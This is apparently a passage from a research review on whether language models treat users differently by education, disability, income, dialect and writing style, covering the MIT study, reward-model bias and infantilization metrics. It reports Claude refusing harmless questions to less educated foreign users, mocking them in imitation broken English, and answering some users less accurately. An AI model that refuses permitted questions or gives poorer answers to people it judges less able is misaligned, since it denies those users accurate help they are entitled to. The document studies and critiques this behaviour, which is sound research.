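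Poole-Dayan and colleagues read through the refusals and labeled their tone. They found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. It would be easy to mistake this for a share of all Claude's answers, which is much lower. For less educated foreigners, it works out as

0.109 × 0.4374 ≈ 0.048

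or about one reply in 21. If less educated Americans are included and the two groups count equally, the average refusal rate is about 7% and the share is about 3%.

Those shares leave out condescending replies that answered the question. For example, when Alexei asked what to call a diagram that shows values as rectangles of equal width, Claude correctly told him it was a bar graph, but in imitation broken English that ended a sentence with "da?". The true share of condescending replies is therefore probably higher than 3% to 5%, though nobody has measured by how much.

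Claude gave several reasons for refusing. Sometimes it suggested that the subject was beyond the user, as when it declined a technical question because it seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". At other times it treated the question as dangerous. It answered a question about which bombs release more of their energy as heat when it was given no biography of the user, but it told a less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and offered to talk about fishing instead. The topics it refused to discuss with less educated users from Iran or Russia included nuclear power, weapons, drugs, anatomy and the September 11 attacks. Caution about nuclear power in a conversation with an Iranian looks more like suspicion than a low opinion of the user's abilities, so a rise in refusals alone doesn't show that a model has judged someone to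 be less able.

The mimicry could be mockery, but a model could also write the same sentence because it has mistaken itself for the user. When asked what a monkey would learn in a human household, Claude began, "I tink da monkey gonna learn ta interact wit da humans", which reads as mockery. But in reply to a question about investing, Claude opened with a stage direction about speaking broken English and went on to describe life in "my village". It seems to have treated the biography as a part to play and switched from the Assistant's voice to Alexei's. Vaugrante and colleagues print a similar reply from Llama 3-8B. After a biography of a Memphis man who left school in third grade, Llama introduced itself as "a simple fella from Memphis" and then answered the question correctly. The refusal about "your small village" can't be read as the model mistaking itself for the user, since it plainly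 addresses someone else.

### What else could explain the gap

Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that their results may be exaggerated because many of the biographies were written by language models, which tend to caricature the people they describe. Few real users resemble Alexei. The researchers also acknowledge that people rarely give a chatbot their biography before asking an exam question. Chatbots with a memory feature do, however, carry personal details from one conversation into the next.

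Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this worry in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. They gave seven models information about a user's age, gender or race in six different ways, including names, explicit statements and past conversations. Highly explicit statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler signs did. They didn't test education, but if it works the same way, tests that use a biography stating a lack of schooling will overstate how differently models treat someone who merely writes like Jimmy.

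Another possibility is that the models were reacting to a mismatch between the biography and the question. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting descriptions of users before factual questions from five benchmarks. Some described a person who might well ask the question, and others were picked at random. Random descriptions lowered the accuracy of Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller model from the same family as Opus, from 88% to 60% on trivia questions and from 40% to 18% on biomedical ones. When the user was described as a professional swimmer from Colombia, the model said it had no relevant knowledge about who invented the hovercraft, though it named the inventor correctly without a description.

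Akpinar and colleagues then looked at 2,000 examples, from all the models they tested, in which a random description changed whether the answer was correct. They used a language model to help sort the replies into types, which could overlap. The models claimed not to know the answer in 868 cases, remarked on the mismatch in 565, and refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user in 206. In 35 cases, the model took on the identity of the person described, as Claude did with Alexei.

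Claude made the same kind of remark when refusing Alexei's questions. When he asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude objected that this had nothing to do with fishing, cars or folk music. But the mismatch between a user's interests and the question can't be the whole explanation, because Jimmy's hobbies are just as far from human biology, and so is computational linguistics, which the foreign PhD students study. Claude refused less educated Americans and educated foreigners about as often as it refused a user with no biography, and refused more often only when the user was both foreign and less educated.

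Personal information can reduce accuracy even when it doesn't suggest that the user is less able. In a simulation for *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), a small language model played a user trying to learn facts from a larger one. The simulated users were about 10.5% less accurate when the larger model had access to a personal history than when it didn't. A drop in accuracy from the no-biography control therefore shows only that the biography did harm. To attribute the harm to education, researchers have to compare biographies that differ only in education. In those matched pairs, only Claude did consistently worse for the less educated user.

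Multiple-choice scores also would not show the difference between the two answers about road salt, because the poorer one is incomplete but not wrong.

### Tests on other models

Vaugrante and colleagues tried to replicate the sandbagging result in June 2024 with six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. They added biographies of very educated or very uneducated users before 750 reasoning problems that they had checked by hand. Accuracy was about 1% lower than normal with either kind of biography, and the difference between the two was 0.1% in favor of the uneducated users. This null result only weakly contradicts the earlier findings. The problems tested reasoning rather than misconceptions, and the uneducated user in their published example is an American. The MIT results suggest that Claude would lose only two or three points for such a user, which is hard to distinguish from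 chance with 750 problems per model.

Akpinar and colleagues came closer to the original design by also testing descriptions of users at three reading levels on three Claude models from 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 31% of the biomedical questions correctly for users at the lowest level and 41% for those at the highest. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the clearest gap on a set of very hard science questions, answering 49% correctly for the lowest level and 54% for the highest. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no significant difference on any of the five benchmarks. Akpinar and colleagues report that the Sonnet models sometimes gave simpler material to users who seemed less capable and got the facts wrong in the process. However, the lowest-level user in their example is "a young student", so the models may have been responding to a child rather than to an adult with little schooling.

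Their comparison of users by expertise showed the opposite pattern. On the biomedical questions, Claude 3 Sonnet was correct 49% of the time for users with the least authority, such as a high school student preparing a science fair project, and 45% of the time for established experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also slightly more accurate for the low-authority users. These results are evidence against the idea that a model gives worse answers to everyone it takes to be less knowledgeable. One difference is that the student has a reason to ask the question, whereas Alexei and the swimmer do not.

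Sonnet 3 also did badly with users described as credulous. It answered 49% of trivia questions correctly for them, compared with 78% for skeptical users, and it often lectured the credulous users about critical thinking in a patronizing tone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly did not do this, and its accuracy on trivia was about the same for both groups.

For models released in 2025, the evidence is less direct. Akpinar and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 with relevant and random descriptions, but not with different reading levels. Random descriptions lowered their scores on the biomedical questions by 3 to 4 points, far less than the 22 points that Claude 3 Sonnet lost. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) built on the MIT study and tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, but its users stated a race or nationality rather than a level of education. These statements affected how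 often Gemma declined to complete the task, while Qwen never declined.

The effect of fluency has the broadest support in recent work. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) created 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help, with varying fluency in English, and gave them to 34 open models. Response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests. The replies mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, but not their spelling mistakes. This suggests that much of the gap comes from models matching the style of the request, which doesn't require any judgment of the writer. The gap is also in writing quality, so it doesn't show that less fluent users get more false answers.

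*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compared responses to users of high and low social status and found that overall differences were small and mostly not significant. Differences were larger within particular subjects, where a language model acting as judge rated the answers to high-status users as more helpful by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Answers to low-status users contained more hedges (such as "perhaps") and more boosters (such as "definitely"), a combination the study describes as patronizing.

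The later tests suggest that the large effects found in Claude 3 Opus are unusual. Newer models seem less affected by who is asking, though some differences remain. Each study changed the questions and user descriptions as well as the models, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to the models. A simple instruction also helps. When Akpinar and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an objective question-answering assistant, the effect of random descriptions on one benchmark shrank from 22% of the model's normal accuracy to 0.3%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues only told their models to choose one of the options.

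### How training could make answers worse

Perez and colleagues' explanation depends on how developers use ratings. Many developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. It gives each reply y to a message x a score, r(x, y). In the standard method, training adjusts the scores until

p(raters prefer reply a to reply b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

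where σ is the same function that turned a probe's output into a probability. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

Sandbagging requires a reward model that scores misconceptions above the truth only when the message shows signs of little schooling. Raters' ignorance alone wouldn't produce this, because if the same raters judged replies to everyone, they would reward the same mistakes for everyone, and the chatbot would become less accurate for professors too. The reward model could learn this pattern if raters wrote the messages themselves, since their vocabulary and spelling would then tend to correlate with the gaps in their knowledge.

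The results from MIT fit this account only in part. If raters' mistaken beliefs are the cause, accuracy should fall most on questions that invite a popular mistake. TruthfulQA marks 437 of its questions as adversarial, meaning they target a weakness in models' truthfulness. GPT-4 and Llama did significantly worse for less educated users on these questions but not on the other 380. Claude, which had by far the largest education effect, showed no such pattern. Its biggest losses were on SciQ, a set of ordinary science questions, and many of those losses were refusals. Raters' mistaken beliefs don't explain refusals, such as declining to say when ovulation occurs.

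To explain the refusals, Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that post-training may discourage a model from answering when it might misinform the user. Claude evidently had the information, because it gave other users the correct answers. A model trained to be careful with people who seem vulnerable could withhold harmless facts from them. The experiment didn't test this conjecture about Anthropic's training.

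Reward models can be less accurate when text is in African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 messages, each with a better and a worse reply. They used software to translate the messages and replies into African American English, then checked whether each model still scored the better reply higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, one model correctly scored a supportive answer above a refusal to help, but scored the refusal higher after translation.

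All 17 models also gave the translated replies lower scores than the originals. But when Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard American English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. Some of the bias in the first test may therefore be a response to clumsy machine translation. Neither test is decisive, though, because the human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no message to reply to, which is an unusual input for a reward model.

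If a reward model is less reliable for one group's messages, post-training will improve the answers that group receives less. This could lower quality without any rater or model judging the group's abilities. The accuracy test doesn't quite show that this happens, because it translated the replies as well as the messages, and chatbots usually answer in standard English. African American English is also a dialect and not a sign of little schooling, so the study shows that a bias can enter through reward models but doesn't show that a bias about education enters this way.

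Mire and colleagues' last experiment makes Claude's mimicry harder to explain. When the message was in African American English, all 17 reward models scored a reply in standard English higher than one in the same dialect. If Anthropic's reward model did the same, post-training should have discouraged Claude from answering Alexei in broken English.

Pretraining explains the mimicry more easily than post-training does. In learning to predict text, a network learns that people in a conversation often talk alike, and that a character who left school early may not know what an amniotic egg is. If a biography pulls the model away from the Assistant and toward that character, the model would both mimic the user's speech and give wrong answers. In that case, the accuracy gap should already be present in a model trained only to predict text, and post-training should shrink it by strengthening the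 Assistant. If the gap instead comes from raters, as in Perez and colleagues' explanation, it should be small at first and grow during post-training. Developers could check this by running the same biographies and questions on a model before and after post-training.

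## Unrequested simplification and useful adaptation

The answer about road salt given to the early school leaver left out the warning about −21 °C, but a simpler answer is often better. Most people who ask why salt melts ice don't want a paragraph on dissolved ions, and a chatbot that wrote for everyone as if they were chemists would serve them badly. We need a way to distinguish talking down to a reader from ordinary adaptation before we treat a simpler answer as a harm, let alone as a sign of a low opinion of the reader.

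### Adapting and talking down

Four questions help to separate the two:

- Did the user ask for a simpler answer?
- Does the clue behind the simplification bear on what the user can follow? "I've never studied chemistry" does, and "I use a wheelchair" doesn't.
- Does the answer leave out something the user needs, or does it only use easier words?
- Would the user, having seen both versions, choose the simpler one?

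No single question separates talking down from useful adaptation. A good doctor uses plain words without being asked, and someone who asks for a two-sentence summary can't complain about missing detail. Simplification is clearly talking down when nobody asked for it, the clue that prompted it was irrelevant, it removes content the reader needs, and the reader would have preferred the unsimplified version. For the user who left school at fifteen, simpler vocabulary is defensible, because leaving at that age is some evidence of not having studied ions. But it doesn't justify dropping the temperature limit, which takes no chemistry to understand.

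All four questions concern the answer and its reader. None of them settles whether the model formed an estimate of the user.

### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, studied how language models answer expert-level questions from users who have mentioned a disability. They call an unrequested loss of technical depth in these answers epistemic infantilization. They put 500 questions in ten subjects, from physics to sports, to five open models: GPT-OSS, Mistral, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Gemma. Each model answered every question without a disclosure (the control) and again after each of 26 disclosures, which makes 65,000 pairs of answers. Ten disclosures were single sentences, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." The other 16 were earlier messages in the same conversation asking for help with something like screen-reader settings.

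Some of the differences were large. One model's control answer about the Higgs boson included the relevant symmetry group, the Higgs potential and the relations that give particles their masses. When the user mentioned being blind and using a screen reader, the model left out almost all of this and wrote about an "invisible medium" and a "ripple" instead. Screen readers can read out properly formatted equations, so blindness was no reason to remove them. Another user got help with a screen reader and then asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price financial options. Instead of deriving it, the model compared options to insurance and offered to go through the mathematics if the user wanted.

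To measure such losses across all the pairs, Upadhyay and colleagues built two indices. The Epistemic Accessibility Response Score (EARS) measures lost content, so a higher score is worse:

EARS = 0.45F + 0.30C + 0.15J + 0.10R

F is the loss of mathematical notation. If d is the density of notation in the control and d′ is its density after the disclosure, then F = max(0, 1 − d′/d). C is the share of the control's rigorous sentences that have no close match in the other answer, according to a program that compares meanings. J is the loss of technical terms, and R is the loss of connecting words such as "therefore". The Infantilization Bias Index (IBI) adds tone:

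IBI = 0.60 EARS + 0.40 PS

The pedagogy shift (PS) goes up when an answer gains analogies, phrases like "simply put", direct address to the reader, offers to adjust the level, or remarks that underestimate the reader. Both indices run from 0 to 1. On average, EARS was 0.340 and IBI was 0.229. PS was only 0.062, so most of the measured difference was in content.

None of the four parts of EARS can be negative, so gains never offset losses. When an answer has more notation than the control, for example, F is zero. Suppose that a model's notation varies at random, with a density of 4 in half of its answers and 8 in the other half. If we compare two answers to the same question, neither with a disclosure, the control has 8 and the other answer has 4 a quarter of the time, which gives F = 0.5. Otherwise F is 0, so the average is 0.125, even though nothing has caused a loss. C has the same flaw.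 If two equally rigorous answers make ten points each and have six in common, C is 0.4.

An obvious check is to have each model answer every question twice without a disclosure and score one answer against the other. Upadhyay and colleagues generated one answer per condition and report no such comparison. They acknowledge that individual pairs contain random variation and suggest that combining many pairs reduces the problem. Averaging helps when errors go in both directions, but here they all push the score up. The 95% confidence interval for EARS runs from 0.301 to 0.387 and excludes zero, but an interval for pairs of control answers would very likely exclude zero too, so the disclosures could account for most of the 0.340 or very little.

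This also makes the subjects hard to compare. Art had the highest C, at 0.71. Mentioning a disability may harm answers about art more than answers about other subjects, but two essays on a painting are also more likely to make different points than two explanations of how a drug works. The paper's overall average for C, 0.695, is hard to reconcile with its figures for the ten subjects, which average about 0.43.

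Another problem is that F treats formatting as content. It counts typesetting commands, Greek letters and units, so a model that writes an equation out in words for a screen-reader user can score much the same as one that deletes it. Physics had the highest EARS of any subject, at 0.532. Its F was 0.80, but its C was only 0.24, which means that most of the rigorous sentences in the physics answers had a close match after the disclosure. When Upadhyay and colleagues left F out, physics dropped from first place to seventh.

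One of their measures, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, can rise or fall, so random variation would tend to cancel out in the average. The formula estimates a school grade from the length of words and sentences. After a disclosure, the average fell by 0.86 of a grade, from 12.7 to 11.8, so the wording probably did become somewhat simpler. Even this may not be an effect of disability, because 16 of the 26 disclosures came with an earlier exchange that the control didn't have. A casual question about a printer might also have made the next answer less formal. A control with an unrelated earlier exchange would show whether that was the cause.

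Upadhyay and colleagues also tried 66 combinations of question and disclosure on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They picked these combinations from those that had scored high with the open models, so the results don't indicate how common the problem is in commercial models. A positive score also doesn't establish that these models have the problem, because the index would rarely be zero for any two answers. They describe this test as exploratory and don't rank the models.

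*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of medical answers, deals with omissions more carefully. It varied the wording of 60 low-risk health questions to make 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese. Half used the vocabulary of someone who knows medical terms, and half used plainer, less precise language. For example, one version asked about the "mechanism of immune protection" of the HPV vaccine, and another asked how the "shot" helps protect the body. The users disclosed nothing about themselves. Two medically trained members of the team checked that each version asked for the same information.

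The five models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and the older Llama 3.3 70B. A language model then scored each answer for missing information from 1 (best) to 5, using a checklist for each question. It was instructed not to penalize plain language, and to mark an answer down only for leaving out or blurring something the user needed to judge the situation, such as a threshold, a timeline, a risk or a next step. On a sample of 230 answers, its scores matched human scores exactly 82% of the time and were never more than one point off.

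Less health-literate wording made the score worse by 0.117 points on average. This effect is small, as the average difference between the best and worst models was nearly seven times as large. But the score worsened for all five models, and this measure, unlike EARS, would have shown any improvement. The sampled answers contained no factual errors. In one pair, GPT-5.4's answer to the more plainly worded question left out the cutoff of 55 that defines a low glycemic index.

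Xu and colleagues also compared answers in matched pairs. Depending on the model, the less literate version scored at least one point worse in 16.7% to 26.1% of pairs, and at least two points worse in 1.25% to 3.43%. In a fair number of other pairs, the less literate version must have got the fuller answer, so the larger figures are not the share of users who lose out because of how they write. If 16.7% of pairs got worse by one point and the rest stayed the same, the average would change by 0.167, more than the reported 0.117.

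The plainer question may also not call for some of the missing detail. Someone who writes "mechanism" has requested one, whereas "how does it help protect the body" could be answered more briefly. The reviewers judged the two versions equivalent, but a model may reasonably infer that they call for different levels of detail.

Plain language and full content are compatible, at least to some extent. Xu and colleagues used a system prompt to instruct the models to adapt their language to the user and keep the medical content the same. Information loss fell for four of the five models, by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, and rose slightly for DeepSeek. These averages combine both kinds of wording, so they don't show whether the gap between them narrowed.

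### Clues with little bearing on ability

A user's choice of words is at least some evidence of what they will understand, but a physical disability is no evidence of whether they can follow physics, so Upadhyay and colleagues use sensory and motor disabilities as their main comparison. Some of the disclosures of these disabilities even suggest technical skill, since one user writes Python code by voice and another is planning to attend a physics conference. The cognitive disclosures are harder to interpret because one mentions an intellectual disability, and in a few of the longer ones the user asks for literal instructions or small steps, which is close to requesting a simpler answer.

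If the models were estimating what each user could understand, we might expect cognitive disclosures to have a much larger effect than sensory and motor ones. EARS was only 0.013 higher for cognitive disclosures, a difference that could be due to chance. The models may simplify after any mention of disability. But we would also expect nearly uniform scores if EARS mostly measured ordinary variation between answers. The tone became slightly more patronizing after cognitive disclosures, though the requests for literal or step-by-step help could have caused that.

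Upadhyay and colleagues say they make no claim that the models infer anything about a user's mind. They are less careful in their supplementary material, where they describe a model that simplifies for a blind user as encoding the assumption that blind people can't understand complex mathematics. The disclaimer fits their evidence better, since they examined only the models' answers, not their activations. One explanation they suggest involves no estimate of the user. Writing about assistive technology is usually in plain language, so a model may have learned that plain language tends to follow a mention of disability.

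Income correlates with schooling across a population, but it is similarly weak evidence about whether a particular student can follow an explanation. In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of 100 Indian and 100 American students to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5-32B. The descriptions combined income with attributes such as gender, disability, college and caste or race. The models explained mathematics and science problems to the student in one task, and picked one of five ready-made explanations of varying difficulty in the other.

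Every model gave or chose more advanced explanations for high-income students than for low-income ones. Gupta and colleagues report effects ranging from 0.21 to 0.81 in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The smallest effect comes from GPT-4o-mini's explanations of Indian engineering entrance problems, which averaged a school grade of 11.11 for high-income students and 10.68 for low-income ones, a difference few readers would notice. The largest comes from a task in which Qwen played the student and chose an explanation for itself, so it reflects Qwen's prediction of what such a student would choose. Across all the attributes combined, the gap between the most privileged and most disadvantaged students reached 2.55 grades.

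The effect of disability was less consistent. GPT-4o-mini's explanations for American students were about three-quarters of a grade simpler if the student was disabled, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to write more complex explanations for disabled Indian students.

However, the models made these simplifications in response to a request to tailor the explanation. The system prompt described the model as an assistant that helps personalize learning materials, and the request was for an explanation "suitable for this student's background and learning level". The student's description contained no grades or test scores, so the model had little except social background to go on. The audit therefore shows that models will use income as a clue to ability when they have to tailor an answer, but not that they would do so if a user merely mentioned being short of money.

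The most troubling result concerns students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, which admit people through a famously hard entrance exam. When the models explained problems from that exam, students with low or middle incomes and from disadvantaged castes got explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than their richer, higher-caste peers did. The models treated them differently even though all these students had passed the exam, which is much better evidence of ability than income or caste.

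The scores measure reading level and don't directly measure content. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen explained a problem about a lamp and a capacitor to two students. For a rich student at an Indian Institute of Technology, it wrote at grade 18.66 and began by inferring from the "prestigious institution" that the student understood basic physics. For a poor, disabled student from a rural area, it wrote at grade 8.42 and spent so long on definitions that it hit the length limit while still on the basics, so this student did lose content. But the rich student's explanation was no more accurate about the capacitor's voltage. Both explanations calculate it by subtracting 100 volts from 200, which is wrong for alternating current (the correct value is about 173 volts).

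Gupta and colleagues do not say which level of difficulty is best for learning, so a lower grade level could be a loss, an improvement or neither.

### What readers prefer

The best evidence that disability disclosures make answers worse comes from human ratings. Upadhyay and colleagues recruited 100 students and professionals with relevant backgrounds and showed them pairs of answers in random order, without revealing which one had followed a disclosure. In 82.4% of 300 judgments, the raters chose the answer without a disclosure as giving better access to the knowledge in question. They chose the other answer 3.6% of the time and had no preference in 14.0%. Random variation between answers would have split their choices about evenly, so it can't explain this result. How far the result generalizes depends on whether the pairs were typical, and the description of the procedure omits how they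 were selected. The raters also weren't the people the answers were for, though there is no obvious reason a deaf engineer would want less of the derivation than they did.

People often prefer an answer that fits what they know. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 participants, mostly students, used a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. For each of 1,270 questions, they rated their own expertise from novice to expert, then rated two answers, one ordinary and one matched to that level. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the matched ones. More than half of the questions came from self-described novices in the subject, so many of the preferred answers were presumably simpler. Because participants saw both versions, they also had some idea of what the simpler one left out.

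In a follow-up with 16 of the participants, a model estimated each person's expertise from the wording of their questions and the rhythm of their typing, with ten earlier examples from the same person to learn from. Satisfaction was 3.59 for ordinary answers, 3.98 for answers matched to the estimated level and 4.01 for answers matched to the level participants had reported. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. Participants were happier with the matched answers even though they hadn't asked for a change of level, which is a good reason not to treat every unrequested simplification as an insult.

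Unlike the clues in the other experiments, the estimate in this study was about how much a person knew about one question, and it could change with the next. The same student might be an expert on scheduling algorithms and a novice on spectroscopy. The estimate didn't require the model to treat anyone as generally less able. The evidence is limited to satisfaction among a small group of young people, though, and Park and colleagues didn't show that anyone learned more from the matched answers.

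Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, asked people how strongly they agreed with common financial misconceptions, on a scale from −100 to 100, and had a version of GPT-4o argue against the one each person held most firmly. The chatbot pitched its arguments at the person's level of financial sophistication, or at least three levels above or below it. Matched arguments reduced belief in the misconception by 54 points on average, 29 points more than arguments below the person's level. Arguments above the person's level worked about as well as matched ones.

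People also rated the chatbot as less competent and less useful when its arguments were below their level. Taken at face value, this means underestimating someone is a worse mistake than overestimating them, and a chatbot that talks down to people undermines its own advice.

However, the groups may not have been comparable. A chatbot can only aim three levels below someone who is already fairly sophisticated, and an earlier experiment in the same paper found that sophisticated people changed their minds about 23 points less. That could account for much of the 29-point gap. Ross and colleagues also removed people who failed attention checks, finished too quickly or said too little on the topic, which left 44% of the matched group but 80% of the group that got simpler arguments. If the people who remained in the matched group were unusually engaged, matching would look more effective than it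 is.

Language models can have difficulty writing at the right level even when someone specifies it. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked an early version of GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for people with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Human raters who weren't told the intended level identified it only about half of the time, compared with 79% of the time for explanations the researchers had found on the web. Most of GPT-4's explanations seemed to be written for high school students, regardless of the intended reader. Newer models may have better control over difficulty, but a model that lacks it will sometimes write too simply for a graduate even when told that the reader is one.

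## Whether the model responds to the person or to the wording

A chatbot's answer can change because the text of the prompt changed, even if the model formed no estimate of who wrote it. We have to rule this out before concluding that the early school leaver got a less detailed answer about road salt because of something the model inferred about them.

### Four routes to a plainer answer

The early leaver's message could have led to the plainer answer in at least four ways:

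1. The model infers something about the person. It estimates that the writer has had little schooling, and the estimate makes the answer simpler.
2. The model mirrors the style of the message. Plain questions tend to get plain replies in its training text, so it carries on in the same way.
3. The topic affects the answer. Ice on roads brings up trucks and winter driving, while the freezing point of water brings up chemistry.
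4. The model misunderstands the question. The writer wanted to know how salt works and when it stops working, but the wording left this open, and the model answered an easier question.

A language model needs a user model only to infer something about the person. The routes can also combine, because the model may base that inference on the writer's style or topic.

### The same questions after different conversations

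One way to study this is to ask the same question after different conversations. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) put each of PRISM's 8,011 real conversations, for which the users' traits are known, before the same set of questions. The questions were about whether to see a doctor, what the law allows, whether the user qualifies for a government benefit, what starting salary to ask for, and what the facts are on politically charged subjects. The right answer was always yes, no or a number, and it didn't depend on who was asking.

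The two models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, responded differently to different groups. In some of the five areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. A statistically significant difference can still be small, and the largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400.

Kearney and colleagues attribute the differences to hidden inferences about users' identities. But they didn't examine which features of the conversations produced the differences, and they acknowledge that some users may have stated their identity outright. People of different ages and backgrounds also talk to chatbots about different topics, and a model could be responding to the topics alone.

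Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, repeated most of this experiment to find out how large the differences are and what drives them. They used the PRISM conversations and added 26,521 from the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants live in India and the United States. After each conversation, they put 50 questions from each of the five areas to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, and averaged the answers for each area.

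Many of the differences between groups were significant, but all were small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, the average gap was between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points, or at most about one question in 50. Education and English proficiency were among the traits that made the least difference. But two conversations could lead to salary recommendations as much as $20,000 apart.

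They also tested whether Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, could identify users' traits from the PRISM conversations by choosing from short lists. The table gives its scores (micro-averaged F1, which for single-choice questions is the percentage of correct answers).

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Random guessing | Always naming the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
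| Gender | 58.6 | 33.3 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 25.0 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 25.0 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 33.3 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 33.3 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat both baselines only on gender and English proficiency. On education it did no better than chance, partly because it often chose the middle of the three levels. Education may be harder to infer than English proficiency because fluency shows in almost anything a person writes, while a graduate and a school leaver may ask about credit card debt in much the same words.

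Kimi might have done better if the researchers had not switched off its step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs. A direct question can also miss an estimate that a model doesn't state, so Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Gemma and Llama. When they balanced two groups so that guessing would be right half the time, the best probes scored around 70 out of 100, and English proficiency was again the easiest trait to detect. Earlier probes had scored above 90% on role-played conversations, but the wording alone revealed the user's traits in those conversations. Real conversations seem to contain far less information about schooling, or at least these models extract far less of it.

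### How much topic explains

To find out what does predict the answers, they described each conversation by its topic, the user's traits and many features of its language, such as emotion, politeness and reading ease. They then predicted the average answer from a weighted sum of these features. If y is the actual answer and ŷ the prediction, the method chooses the weights β that minimize

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ₁ Σ |β| + λ₂ Σ β²

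The first term is the prediction error. The other two penalize large weights, so a feature gets a large weight only if it improves the predictions enough to make up for the penalty.

Topics usually got the largest weights. In Llama's salary advice after Community Alignment conversations, the largest weight for a topic was about 4,200, and the largest for any trait of the user was 84. All the features together accounted for 78% of the variation. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or job hunting. More strangely, users who had been discussing pets were more likely to get advice to see a doctor than users who had asked for creative writing.

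Topic was a weaker predictor on PRISM, where the researchers had only 22 broad topics and about 30% of conversations fitted none of them. They also compared pairs of PRISM users. Gemma's salary recommendations for two users differed by an average of $1,681 if the users shared neither a topic nor a demographic group, $1,677 if they shared only a group, $1,508 if only a topic, and $1,483 if both. Sharing a topic therefore reduced the difference much more than sharing a group did. But recommendations for users who shared both still differed 88% as much as those for users who shared neither, so most of the variation must come from something else, such as the details of each conversation.

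These results don't rule out the possibility that the model is responding to an estimate of the user. The regression compares topics with users' actual traits, but a model can act only on the traits it infers, rightly or wrongly. It might infer that someone asking about luxury travel is a well-paid professional and recommend a higher salary. Most Community Alignment participants got their opening question from a list, so the topic reveals little about their actual finances, but the model has no information about where the question came from. The regression also didn't include income, so any such inference would show up as an effect of topic. Alternatively, talk of expensive hotels might simply make a larger number more likely to come next. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, though the effect of pets on medical advice is hard to trace to any estimate of the user.

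Topics stand in for groups to some extent. Younger people in PRISM asked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. But adding topics to the regression reduced the weights on users' traits by only about 15% on average, so most of the traits' small influence remains unexplained.

### Reading level and dialect

Wording can change an answer even when the topic stays the same. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) took questions about health, pay and the law from Kearney's collection and signaled the user's race or gender in several ways. They put a name or an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male" in the chatbot's memory, or placed an earlier conversation before the question. For race, they also translated the question into African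 American English. This produced 14.8 million prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

How users signaled their race affected the answers more than which race they signaled. The effect of a signal was measured as the shift in the answer to each question compared with no signal. These shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users who gave the same type of signal, but at only about 0.66 between different types of signal from users of the same race.

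They then predicted the answers from the prompt's reading level, the race it signaled, and the race the model named when asked who the user was. Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations of model and subject, and the model's guess was significant in seven. With so many prompts, even trivial effects reach significance, so their size matters more than their significance. One school grade of reading level made a difference of $254 in GPT-5.2's salary advice, while the model's guess about race made a difference of $1,239. Reading level may also partly reflect how the prompt signaled race, since earlier conversations raised it and dialect lowered it.

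These results support both explanations. The wording and the model's guess about the person each predict the answers, and the guess mattered more than the race the prompt signaled.

OLMo 2 is the best example of a model responding to wording without any apparent guess about the user. It never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet its answers changed with dialect more than those of the other two models, by between 4% and 8% depending on the subject. OLMo might have had an unstated estimate of the user's race. It might also have misunderstood the prompts, because translating them into dialect altered the question. One prompt began "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days", which a model unfamiliar with the dialect might take to mean that the problem was over.

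### Matching the user's style

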